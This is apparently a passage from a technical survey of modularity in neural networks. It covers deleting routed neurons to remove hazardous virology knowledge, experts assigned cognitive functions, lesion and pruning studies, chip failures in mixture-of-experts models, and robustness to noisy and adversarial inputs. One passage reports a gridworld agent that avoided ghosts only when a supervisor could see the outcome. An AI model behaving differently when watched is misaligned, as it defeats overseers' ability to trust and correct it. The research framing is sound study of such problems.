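Absorption is valuable because developers can rarely label everything they want to remove. One experiment aimed to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The researchers added extra neurons, routed selected words from the labelled forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. When all of them were labelled, the removal best resisted retraining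 if the stories were left out.

The routed model performed worse on the other stories, and more so as the researchers routed more data. A rival design separated the knowledge more strictly during use by giving forest stories their own expert, which ran only on labelled stories. This made the knowledge harder to remove, and the method failed unless every forest story had a label, because the main expert learned about forests from the unlabelled ones.

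### What the deletion removed

The largest test concerned knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words from virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They then deleted these neurons and trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text to repair the general damage. Finally, they trained it for 20 steps on two texts from the hazardous biology collection to see how easily the knowledge would return.

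| Text | Original loss | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Ordinary educational web pages | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deleting the neurons initially did more damage to ordinary text than to biology, so the rest of the model clearly depended on neurons that were supposed to hold virology. Biology suffered more only after the further training. The model then gave a typical correct token about 17% less probability than before in the biology texts, and about 3% less in ordinary ones. Leaving out the 20 routed words hardly changed the result, so the effect extended beyond them.

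This is evidence that the method confined some knowledge, but the network counts as independently disruptable only if repair is allowed. A higher loss also doesn't prove that the model had become useless to someone seeking dangerous information.

A separate experiment produced modules that worked better alone. An agent in a grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, but only in some episodes could the supervisor see which one it had reached. The network had one expert for each destination, and in those episodes training updated only the expert for the destination reached. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when the supervisor could see the result and to approach them otherwise. Using the diamond expert alone avoided this problem. With 5% of the squares under supervision, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision. Cloud and colleagues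 caution that the approach requires the remaining expert to behave coherently alone, and that in many systems it would not.

### Experts with assigned functions

In the grid, the two functions were simple and the supervisor could name them exactly. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned much broader functions to the parts of a language model. They copied every transformer block of a pretrained model four times, including its attention sublayer, and named the copies after networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one copy per layer. Training had three stages:

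1. A language model labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked examples with one of the four functions, and each expert learned from the tokens in its own sentences.
2. The researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, without labels.

The division largely survived the third stage, although nothing in that stage enforced it. Arithmetic problems went mainly to the logic expert and social situations to the social expert. The router's tendency to select the social expert also correlated (0.7) with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. These ratings came from another study, so they are independent evidence.

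AlKhamissi and colleagues used ablations to test whether the design achieved its aim of functional modularity. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly increased it. A double dissociation would also require a social task on which performance falls without the social expert but not without the logic expert. For social behaviour, the study gives sample responses, such as one that became more analytical and less empathetic without the social expert. Removing the language expert reduced performance on most tasks, and some varied reasoning tasks relied on several experts.

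Encapsulation was not a goal, and an expert can draw on all the preceding tokens, including those that other experts processed.

The abstract claims that the model outperforms or matches comparable ones. The results for the largest version, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, are more mixed:

| Benchmark | Dense model | Experts without assigned functions | Experts with assigned functions |
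|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.0% | 51.6% | 57.2% |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 14.4% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 44.1% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

Training the four copies with assigned functions worked better than training them without. But across all eight benchmarks in the study, the model with assigned functions averaged 52.2%, below the dense model's 53.4%, even though its layers have about four times as many parameters to store. These drawbacks are small compared with those of sparse weights.

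### Whether an expert deserves its label

Salatiello formally defines a model as modular if its output can be written as a combination of its modules' outputs. The four-expert model meets this definition whatever its experts compute, so we need separate evidence that the experts' names describe what they do, as we did for the supposed virology neurons.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the experts with localisers they had borrowed from brain imaging for earlier work. The localiser for demanding reasoning mostly selected units in the logic expert, as expected. The language localiser selected more units in the language expert in early layers, but more in the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind localiser selected few units in the social expert, although it did better in the larger model. This localiser compares only 10 pairs of texts, against 240 for language, so it may be at fault.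 The social expert could also be responding to social vocabulary without doing the reasoning its name implies, and the routing results can't rule this out.

The labels also depended on the architecture. When the experts were only feed-forward sublayers with shared attention, as in a standard mixture-of-experts model, the same training produced the intended division in a model with 1 billion parameters but not in models with 1.7 and 3 billion. Nobody has yet shown that the version with whole blocks works beyond 3 billion parameters, which is small for a current language model.

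AlKhamissi and colleagues propose comparing the model with the brain as an external check, but note that suitable recordings are scarce for functions other than language. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison using six "experts" for domains such as numbers, space and social life. Each expert is a complete language model specialised by prompting or further training, so the results do not concern modules within one network.

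They used each expert's activations to predict brain activity in people who heard or read the same text. For each brain region, they then ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. By chance, the expert whose domain matched the region would have an average rank of 3.5. Its average rank was better than that in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. Experts in unrelated subjects or in styles such as pirate English did not produce a comparable pattern.

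The effect is smaller than this consistency suggests. The matched experts ranked an average of 0.55 places better than chance. But the researchers had tuned several settings, and when they repeated the tuning with shuffled labels, the experts still ranked 0.31 places better than chance. Tuning could therefore account for more than half of the improvement, though the remainder was statistically reliable.

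Shuffling the labels would also be a good test for the model with four experts. A researcher could remove each expert in turn and measure the drop in accuracy on a language, a logic, a social and a world-knowledge task. If the labels are right, the intended pairing of experts with tasks should have the largest total drop of the 24 possible pairings. An expert that all four tasks need equally would not distort the comparison, because it would add the same amount to every pairing.

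## Resistance to localised damage

Resistance to damage can mean that a system keeps the function of the damaged part, or that it keeps all its other functions. Modular design is meant to provide only the second kind. For example, if removing a model's logic expert impairs logic and nothing else, the expert is correctly labelled, but the model would also lose its logic if an accident destroyed that expert. The two kinds of resistance are even in tension, because researchers show that a function can be disrupted independently by finding a lesion that stops only that function, which also shows that the function is not robust to that lesion.

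### Four functions in 400 units

Suppose two networks each have 400 units in a row and perform four functions. In the block network, each function has its own 100 adjacent units. In the spread network, every function uses all 400. If damage destroys units 1 to 100, which form one block, the block network loses one function. In the spread network, every function loses a quarter of its units. All four still work if each can tolerate a loss of 30%, but all four fail if each can tolerate only 20%.

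The result also depends on where the damage falls:

| Units lost | Loss that a function tolerates | Functions lost, block network | Functions lost, spread network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 1–100 | 20% | 1 | 4 |
| 51–150 | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| 51–150 | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Every fourth unit | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Every fourth unit | 20% | 4 | 4 |

Blocks limit the harm only if the damage is local and mostly stays within their boundaries. When the damage is scattered, the networks with and without blocks perform equally well.

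An engineer who doesn't know how much loss the functions tolerate has to choose between a better average and a better worst case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that losing units 1 to 100 would disable all four functions in the spread network. That network would then lose 0.8 functions on average (20% of 4), compared with 1 for the block network, but it is the only one of the two that could lose all four.

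Spare copies can reduce the tension between surviving localised damage and being able to remove one function alone. Suppose each of four functions has two copies of 50 units, placed 200 units apart, and either copy is enough. Damage to any 100 adjacent units then leaves at least one copy of every function, so all four survive. A researcher who knows the layout can still stop one function alone by removing both of its copies. However, each function has to work with only 50 units.

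Real functions seldom fail all at once. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) defines a system as fault-tolerant if it still works properly after a fault, and as degrading gracefully if its performance declines in a controlled way as the damage grows. The older studies it reviews contradict each other. One found that a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, could tolerate losing up to 40% of its parts, while others found that tolerance depended on the training method and the initial weights. A network can also perform adequately up to some level of damage and then fail abruptly, as the spread network does.

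### Redundancy and distributed robustness

Redundancy and degeneracy can both help an organism survive the loss of a part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares redundancy to a boat with two engines and degeneracy to a boat with sails and oars. Running out of fuel would stop both engines but not the sails or oars, so degeneracy can protect against a problem that would disable all the redundant copies.

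The biologist Andreas Wagner contrasts redundancy with distributed robustness, in which a system keeps working because many different parts contribute to its function, though none is a backup copy of another. The spread network is a simple case of distributed robustness. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, stress that a claim of robustness must specify the disturbance. If the spread network's functions tolerate a 30% loss, it is robust to the loss of 100 units but not 150.

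Parts whose abilities partly overlap can also compensate for a loss indirectly. Suppose Ann can do tasks 1 and 2, Ben can do 2 and 3, and Carla can do 3 and 4. If the person who does task 1 leaves, Ann can move from task 2 to task 1, Ben from 3 to 2, and Carla, who has time to spare, can take over task 3. Carla's spare time covers the loss even though she can't do task 1. *Networked buffering* reports that in simulations of protein systems, this kind of overlap gave more robustness than identical copies. When the simulation allowed only parts directly related to the lost function to respond, the advantage disappeared.

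This matters for artificial networks because they can reassign work only in limited ways. A router that can't use one expert sends the token to the next-best expert, which is a direct substitution rather than a chain of them. Later layers sometimes compensate too, as in the Hydra effect, but only with functions they already learned in training. Overlapping experts may therefore protect less than overlapping proteins do in the simulations.

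### Where modules join

Modular networks can have weak points that less modular networks lack. *Resilience of modular complex networks* (Shai, Kenett and colleagues, 2014) analyses what fraction of nodes can be removed from a random network before its largest connected group falls apart. If nodes fail at random, this fraction depends only on the average number of links per node, not on modularity. With an average of four links per node, the network holds together until about three-quarters of the nodes are gone.

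The result changes if the failures hit the nodes that link modules. Suppose nodes have on average 3.9 links inside their own module and 0.1 to other modules. In Shai and colleagues' model, about 9.5% of nodes (1 − e^(−0.1)) then have at least one outside link. Removing all of them separates the modules but leaves their interiors almost intact. The network collapses abruptly because whole modules drop out of the connected group at once.

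In *Modularity affects the robustness of scale-free model and real-world social networks* (2020), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues found the same weakness in networks of 10,000 nodes. They rewired links so that more of them fell inside modules, then removed nodes in order of importance, measured by either the number of links or the number of shortest paths through a node. More modular networks broke up sooner under both measures. Among 12 real networks, mostly of Facebook pages, those with higher modularity scores were also less robust to the removal of nodes on many shortest paths. In *Robustness and modular structure in networks* (2011), Bagrow, Lehmann and Ahn add that modules can become uncoupled well before a network disintegrates, so a network that still looks connected may already have lost functions that depend on modules working together.

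Connectedness is only a rough guide to what a neural network can do. If four functions never exchange information, separating their modules does no harm. But if the single connection in each direction were cut in the most modular of Béna and Goodman's networks, the two modules could still recognise their own digits but not determine which one to report. Modular wiring concentrates this risk in a few connections, which are easier for an engineer to protect.

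### How many neurons a network can lose

For ordinary networks, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how many neurons can fail without pushing the output beyond a chosen error. Let ε be the largest acceptable error, ε′ the largest error of the undamaged network, and w the size of the largest weight leading to the output. If the network has one hidden layer and its neurons output values between 0 and 1, it can lose any N neurons as long as

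N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w.

A neuron that stops working changes the output by at most w, the largest weight. If the acceptable error is 0.10, the undamaged error is 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. If the largest weight were 0.001, it could lose any 60. A network therefore tolerates damage only if it is more accurate than it needs to be and no single neuron contributes much to the output. These limits assume the worst case, where the most heavily weighted neurons fail when the output depends on all of them, so a typical loss does less harm.

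A neuron that sends wrong values is more dangerous than one that sends nothing. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if there is no limit on the values, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. In a network with several layers, an error can grow on its way to the output. Each later layer can multiply it by up to K × n × w, where K is the steepest slope of the activation function, n is the number of working neurons in the layer, and w is the largest weight leading into that layer. With K = 0.25, n = 100 and w = 0.1, the factor is 2.5, so early damage can be worse than late damage. If w is 0.02 instead, the factor is 0.5 and the error shrinks.

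These formulas are of little use for studying modularity, because they use the largest weight in a layer and ignore which weights are zero. In the block network, one function has zero weights from the other three blocks, so their failures don't affect it, but the bound would still treat them as if they did. The formulas also assume activation functions with a maximum output, which many current networks don't have. In language models, a few activation values are enormous, and some of them come from single experts.

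### Three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, started from massive activations, which are rare values in the residual stream that can be up to 100,000 times as large as others. They traced these values to a few experts, which they call super experts, and found them as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the largest value that each expert outputs.
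2. Identify the layers in which the massive activations form.
3. In those layers, select the experts whose largest value is in the top 0.5% for the whole model and is also more than a tenth of the model's maximum.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the four largest values were 744, 540, 430 and 63.5. A tenth of the maximum is 74.4, so three experts qualify, one in each of three successive early layers. Su and colleagues then skipped these three whenever the router chose them, and compared the result with skipping three experts picked at random:

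| Test | Intact model | Without the three super experts | Without three random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.8% | 56.0% | 77.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| MATH-500, with written reasoning | 88.0% | 1.4% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), with written reasoning | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |

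Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The rise from 8.70 to 59.86 means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 11% to under 2%.

The damaged model still solved 42% of the school problems when it answered without a long chain of reasoning, so Su and colleagues go too far in concluding that it entirely loses its ability to reason. Its scores of zero on the reasoning tests may partly reflect an inability to write long, coherent text, since it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

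Removing the super experts does so much damage because it disrupts attention. The router gives these experts very high scores on the first token of a text, and they write extreme values into that token's vector. Later attention heads then direct much of their attention to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. Without the super experts, the attention it receives falls by about 90%, which affects how the model processes every later token. The super experts therefore support a general mechanism rather than a particular subject. They stand out by the size of their outputs, unlike the members of a standing committee. Although experts have separate weights, losing these three impairs almost everything the model does.

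Other models have the same vulnerability. Removing one of Mixtral's 256 experts lowered its average score from 67.8% to 49.4%. Removing ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts lowered its average on reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so measuring perplexity alone can miss severe damage.

The random comparison shows that a typical expert is dispensable, but not that every expert outside the three super experts is. Its five draws of three experts cover at most 15 of Qwen3's 6,144. Each draw had about a 0.15% chance of including a super expert, so random testing alone would probably have missed all three.

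### Removing a quarter or half of the experts

Storing every expert takes a lot of memory, so many researchers look for experts to delete. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, compared ways of choosing them. One of their own methods, DCEP, keeps a set of experts such that every deleted expert has a similar one among those that remain, with more weight on heavily used experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average scores were:

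| Experts removed from each layer | How they were chosen | General tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| A quarter | At random | 68.6% | 48.9% |
| A quarter | Least used | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| A quarter | DCEP | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| Half | At random | 48.2% | 10.9% |
| Half | Least used | 29.4% | 53.0% |
| Half | DCEP | 56.6% | 60.9% |

Removing a random quarter of the experts did serious damage, unlike removing three at random. Super experts may be part of the reason, because a random quarter would include at least one of the three super experts about 58% of the time. How often an expert is used is not a reliable guide to its importance. When Wang, Tao and colleagues removed the least-used half of the experts, general performance fell further than it did after random removal, and accuracy on MMLU dropped to the level of guessing.

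Which experts are least used also depends on the text the model is processing. The researchers measured use on 32 samples of web text for the general tasks and on mathematical problems for mathematics. With half the experts removed by DCEP, the model scored 75.9% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday English, compared with 56.2% after random removal. But on C-Eval, an exam in Chinese, it scored 44.9%, slightly worse than the 46.3% after random removal. This is some evidence that losing experts can impair one ability and largely spare another, though the two tests also differ in format and difficulty.

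Wang, Tao and colleagues attribute the success of careful pruning to redundancy. By their measures, the number of effectively different outputs in a layer is at most 63–65% of the number of experts. This doesn't mean the model can safely lose an arbitrary third of its experts. Suppose three experts have average outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third is the sum of the other two, so the outputs span only two dimensions, but the router isn't set up to add the first two when the third expert is missing.

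In *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that some of Mixtral's experts are similar overall, although many of their neurons don't match. They also compared ways of reducing Mixtral from eight experts per layer to six. The intact model averaged 80.9%. A method that drops two experts scored 77.3%. One that merges experts by averaging their weights scored 69.7%, even though it tries to align their neurons first and averaging identical experts would have done no harm. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues reached 80.0% by moving individual neurons from the dropped experts to experts with similar neurons, then merging the closest matches. Any overlap between the experts therefore looks more like degeneracy than redundancy.

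All these methods select which parts of a model to remove, whereas hardware failures involve no such selection. The methods' scores are therefore evidence of how much of a model can be removed under favourable conditions.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged the experts that matter most for language, rather than removing those that matter least. They wanted to imitate two kinds of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with little grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

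The researchers damaged each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts in turn and measured the effect on a test of grammar and a test of meaning. They replaced an expert's weights with random numbers instead of silencing it, because injured brain regions often remain active. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's terms, the damaged expert sends wrong values instead of none. These wrong values may explain why damaging any one of 1,020 experts lowered the grammar score at least slightly, since some of the harm could come from the noise rather than the loss of the expert's function.

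Most single lesions had small effects. The most damaging lesion on both tests was to expert 57 in the first layer. It lowered grammatical accuracy from 75.4% to 71.8% and the meaning score, a correlation with human judgements of similarity, from 0.57 to 0.45. Four experts were among the 15 most damaging to lesion on both tests. Wang, Sun and colleagues excluded these four before damaging larger groups, to make the impairments more specific.

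Damaging the top tenth of the experts that mattered for grammar (about 100) lowered accuracy to 57.4% (chance is 50%). Damaging the top tenth of those that mattered for meaning (about 55) lowered the correlation to 0.11. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged grammar experts repeated "classic" five times, and a model with somewhat larger lesions to the meaning experts talked vaguely about "the process of a process".

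The study doesn't establish that grammar and meaning can fail separately, despite the striking resemblance to patients. It scores each group lesion only on its own test, so the grammar lesion might have hurt meaning just as much. It also doesn't compare these lesions with damage to the same number of randomly chosen experts, which might produce incoherent text too. Excluding the four shared experts makes separate impairment more likely, but it also leaves out the damage that would impair the model most broadly.

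Wang, Sun and colleagues then froze the damaged experts and trained the rest of the model on everyday conversations. Grammatical accuracy rose to 65.4%, regaining about 44% of what it had lost to the lesion, while the meaning score regained only about a quarter of its loss. Training on examples from the tests' own datasets raised both scores above their original levels, but this may reflect practice at the test as much as recovery. Recovery through retraining is different from resistance, because a system in use has to cope with the damage before anyone can retrain it.

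### Running with experts missing

Localised damage is a practical problem for companies that run large mixture-of-experts models, because they spread the experts over many chips. If one chip fails, the model loses the experts on it. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 7.9 hours in clusters of 1,024 processors.

Li and colleagues, who work on Huawei's cloud service, tested whether DeepSeek V3 can continue without the lost experts. They barred the router from choosing the missing experts, so it selected the next-best ones. In one condition, the missing experts were evenly spaced, for example every second one. In the other, meant to imitate the worst case, they were the experts the model used most on each test.

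| Share of experts missing | Average of ten scores, evenly spaced | Average of ten scores, most used | GSM8K, evenly spaced | GSM8K, most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 1/32 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| 1/8 | 66.8% | 66.3% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| 1/4 | 64.1% | 62.5% | 53.4% | 31.8% |
| 1/2 | 63.1% | 54.2% | 52.3% | 11.1% |

If the model runs on 32 or more expert chips, losing one barely lowers its scores on these tests. Larger losses do much more damage than the average score shows. Losing the most-used quarter of the experts lowers the average by about six points but halves the score in school mathematics. Most of the other tests are multiple-choice, so even a badly damaged model gets many answers right by guessing. Other rare but important failures may also have little effect on the average. Some research suggests, for example, that a model's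 refusal of unsafe requests depends on a small share of its experts.

The worst case could be much worse than the one Li and colleagues tested. They removed experts by number, so removing expert 5 meant removing it from every layer. They ranked the numbers by total use across all layers. Experts with the same number in different layers have no special relationship, so a layer's most-used expert could survive because the experts with its number in other layers were seldom used.

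The selection also ignored super experts. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V3 come from the same base model, and Su and colleagues found that later training left super experts unchanged in the models they checked, so V3 probably has much the same super experts as R1. Removing every second expert may well have removed several of them, yet the average fell by only about five points. Perhaps losing some super experts is much less harmful than losing all of them. Su and colleagues also skipped the experts' output, which may do more harm than barring the router from choosing those experts, because a barred expert is replaced by another. Their tests differed too, as they gave R1 problems that require long answers.

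Other engineers prefer not to rely on this tolerance. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) rejects running the model without the lost experts because its outputs might be incomplete, and describes a system that restores them from copies, on other chips where possible. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) proposes "shadow experts", exact copies that stay inactive until the original experts fail. Both designs add redundancy from outside the model and work regardless of how the experts divide up their functions.

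### Damage to the parts that all experts share

These tests leave the attention sublayers and the router intact. In Huawei's system, every chip or group of chips that handles attention has a full copy of the attention weights, so losing one doesn't remove any attention weights from the model. The first few layers of DeepSeek V3 have no experts and use dense feed-forward sublayers, each divided among four chips. If one of the four fails, the system stops using the whole group and sends its tokens to another group with the same weights. The experiments therefore don't measure how well the model would work with part of its attention or its dense sublayers missing.

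The chips also depend on one another to exchange data, so one failure can halt the whole system even if the model's weights are modular enough for it to work without the lost experts. A full restart takes 83 seconds, and Li and colleagues reduced this to about 10.

Damage to a router could be worse than damage to an expert. In the earlier layer with four experts, the router gave a token the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0 and chose experts 3 and 1. Destroying expert 2 would not affect this token, because the layer doesn't run that expert for it. Setting the router's weights for expert 2 to zero would only raise its score from −1 to 0, still too low for it to be chosen. But if a fault raised the score to 10, expert 2 would receive more than 99.9% of the weight, and experts 1 and 3 would be almost unused despite being undamaged. If the fault raised the score for every token, the whole layer would depend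 on expert 2.

The example shows what can happen but not how often, and none of the lesion or pruning studies above damaged a router. A router is much smaller than the experts, with only one row of weights per expert. Keeping a second copy of it and comparing the two would therefore take little memory, whereas a second copy of every expert would nearly double the size of the model.

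## Resistance to noisy and adversarial inputs

An undamaged router can also send a token to the wrong expert if the input is noisy or adversarial. A noisy input contains random errors, such as typing mistakes or grain in a photograph. An adversarial input contains small changes that someone chose to make the network fail. In a mixture-of-experts model, either kind of input can disturb the right expert's calculation or change which expert the router chooses. A dense network has no router, so these inputs can only disturb its calculation.

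### Ignoring irrelevant features

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, give a mathematical reason to expect experts to help with noisy inputs. They assume that the data have a hidden modular structure, in which the features fall into separate blocks and each input uses only one block, so its other features are zero. Noise adds a random error to every feature, including those that should be zero. A dense linear model applies one set of weights to all the features. The mixture-of-experts version has the same total number of weights but applies only those for the block in use.

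If each block has one feature, the lowest average squared errors that the two models can reach are

dense: Σ p_i σ² s_i b_i² / (p_i s_i + σ²)

experts: Σ p_i σ² s_i b_i² / (s_i + σ²),

where p_i is the share of inputs that use block i, s_i is the variance of its feature, b_i is the weight that would be correct without noise, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The formulas differ only by the p_i in the first denominator. Since p_i is at most 1, the experts' error is never higher.

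Suppose there are four equally common blocks, each feature has a variance of 4, the noise has a variance of 1, and the correct answer is the value of the feature in use. An expert's best weight is 0.8 rather than 1 because its input is partly noise, and its error is 0.8. With the same weight, the dense model would have an error of 2.72 because it adds up the noise from all four features. Its best weight is 0.5, which lets in less noise but underestimates the answer more, and its error is 2. Without noise, both models would be exact.

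The benefit comes from restricting each expert's inputs, but experts in real models don't have this restriction. Training could still lead a real expert to ignore the features outside its block, since those features carry no information about its answers.

### Tests with the correct expert given

To show that real models have such blocks, Sun and colleagues examined activations in Llama-2-7B. They removed the smallest activations, clustered the features into 20 groups, and assigned each token to the group in which its activations ranked highest. When the features and tokens are sorted by group, strong activations form blocks along the diagonal of the diagram. But this sorting would produce some blocks even from random data, and they don't report a comparison with shuffled activations.

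The advantage can persist when the blocks overlap. In a test on synthetic data, Sun and colleagues created overlap by adding an irrelevant signal to all the features. As this signal grew, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 56.6% for the dense model and from 70.3% to 65.7% for the model with experts, so the gap stayed at 9 to 10 percentage points. The theory covers only linear models, but the pattern also held in a small non-linear network. Over four runs, noise lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points in the dense version and 0.1 points in the version with experts.

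In these synthetic tests, the researchers gave the mixture-of-experts model the correct routing, which identified the features that mattered, however noisy they were. The dense model did not have this information.

### Routing from a noisy input

Sun and colleagues argue that routing is easy to learn when the data have this structure. They prove that a simple classifier, given enough labelled examples, comes close to the best possible router. But even the best possible router makes mistakes if noise hides which block is in use.

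The benefit depends on how reliably the router can identify the right expert from the input. In the example with four features, the best router picks the feature with the largest observed size and is right only about 57% of the time. With the same expert weights, these mistakes raise the error from 0.8 to about 1.8, nearly as high as the dense model's 2. Larger blocks are much easier to recognise. If each block had 20 features with the same variances, the best router would be right more than 99% of the time.

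A disturbance that resembles another block's signal is more dangerous than random noise. Suppose the first feature is in use and has the value 2, so the correct answer is 2, and a disturbance sets the second feature to −3. The correct expert would output 1.6, but the router picks the second expert, which outputs −2.4. The dense model outputs −0.5, which is also wrong but closer, because it still uses the first feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a dense model may handle such cases better.

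Even on clean text, routers don't always find the best expert. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the routes that four language models chose with alternatives requiring the same computation. The router's preferences matched the quality of the routes when the model was confident about the next token, but not on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, where better routes were available.

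### Language and image models with learned routers

Sun and colleagues also ran tests in which the router had to learn its task. They trained small classifiers on the activations of the language model T5-small, then added noise to the activations. With the strongest noise, accuracy in judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by 16.9 points for a single classifier and by 9.5 to 14.0 points for four versions with experts. The results for news topics were inconsistent. In one set, accuracy fell less with experts (about 26 points, against 32), and in another it fell more (7.8 points, against 3.9 to 6.0 for three single classifiers). These comparisons use only the size of the drop, which can make a classifier look more robust if it was less accurate to begin with.

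In another test, they divided the feed-forward sublayers of the larger T5-base into 96 experts. When the model used only 40 of them for each input, it classified sentences with swapped words or typing errors more accurately than the original dense model. This test is more relevant to real language models, though it covers only one task.

The largest difference appeared in image models:

| Model | Clean images | Mild noise | Moderate noise | Severe noise |
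|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 84.3% | 80.7% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| Mixture of experts | 84.8% | 82.4% | 77.9% | 59.7% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse routing, but the models also differed in training method and image size. The mixture-of-experts model received images 384 pixels wide, while the dense model received images 224 pixels wide. Either difference could affect performance on grainy images, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't show that sparse routing caused the difference.

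### Smoothness and adversarial images

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues had earlier studied deliberately altered inputs in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022). They used the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, a small alteration to the input can't change the output much.

If a dense linear model has four features with a weight of 1 each, changing every feature by 0.5 (a change of length 1) moves its output by 2. A change of the same length moves the output of an expert that uses only one of these features by at most 1. More generally, if the data for E experts lie in orthogonal subspaces and the experts' weight vectors have equal length, each expert's Lipschitz constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E. This advantage shrinks or disappears if different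 experts receive similar data.

This calculation assumes fixed routing. Where the router is undecided, smoothness also depends on how much the experts disagree. Puigcerver and colleagues analysed a version that blends two experts' outputs, f_1 and f_2. When both have a weight of one half, the router adds up to

|f_1 − f_2| × ‖s_1 − s_2‖ / 4

to the sensitivity, where s_1 and s_2 are the router's weights for the two experts. If ‖s_1 − s_2‖ is 4, the router adds 8 when the experts output 10 and 2, but only 0.1 when they output 5.1 and 5. A model that runs only the top expert would jump from one output to the other.

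They then compared an image model that had 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, two of them active at a time, with a similar dense model. The mixture-of-experts model made fewer errors over a wide range of alteration sizes, both with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains on altered images. They describe the two models as needing equal computation, but by their own figures the mixture-of-experts model needed about 40% more per image. A dense model that roughly matched its accuracy needed even more.

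The alterations often changed the routing. In one layer, the stronger of two attacks changed up to about half of the expert selections, yet the model kept its advantage. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts give similar outputs for inputs that the router does not clearly assign to one expert over another. If so, the model resists routing errors because its experts partly overlap rather than being cleanly separated.

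### How easily the routing changes

According to *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a router keeps the same experts if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected one. In the earlier layer with scores of 1, −1, 2 and 0 and two active experts, this gap is 1, so errors below 0.5 can't change the choice. If the highest rejected score were 0.98 instead of 0, an error of 0.02 in each score could change the choice.

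In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that a randomly drifting input will eventually cross a boundary where the model switches experts and its output can jump, and that the first crossing almost certainly involves a tie between just two experts. They propose blending in the experts that were nearly chosen when an input is close to a boundary, which removes the jump.

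Measurements of routing changes vary widely. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering the input changed at least one chosen expert for more than half of the tokens in two language models. *L2R* (2026) reports that an ordinary router kept its top expert for 97% of tokens after a little random noise, although one alternative design kept it for only 67%. The studies used different disturbances, and a change to any chosen expert is more common than a change to the top one.

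Wang, Gao and colleagues also tested certificates, which are statistical guarantees that changing up to a given number of words won't change a model's answer. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on film reviews, they found counterexamples to 39% of the certificates from one standard method. Their own method, which also checks the routing, reduced this to 9%, but it certified only 44% of the reviews, compared with 89% for the standard method.

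One proposed explanation for the certificate failures is a change in routing between experts, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard certification method depends only on a model's outputs, so a change of experts inside the model shouldn't invalidate a certificate. The method also relies on estimated constants, and errors in these could have caused the failures instead. All three models in the experiment had experts. Testing dense models in the same way would show whether their certificates fail as often.

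### Routers and experts as weak points

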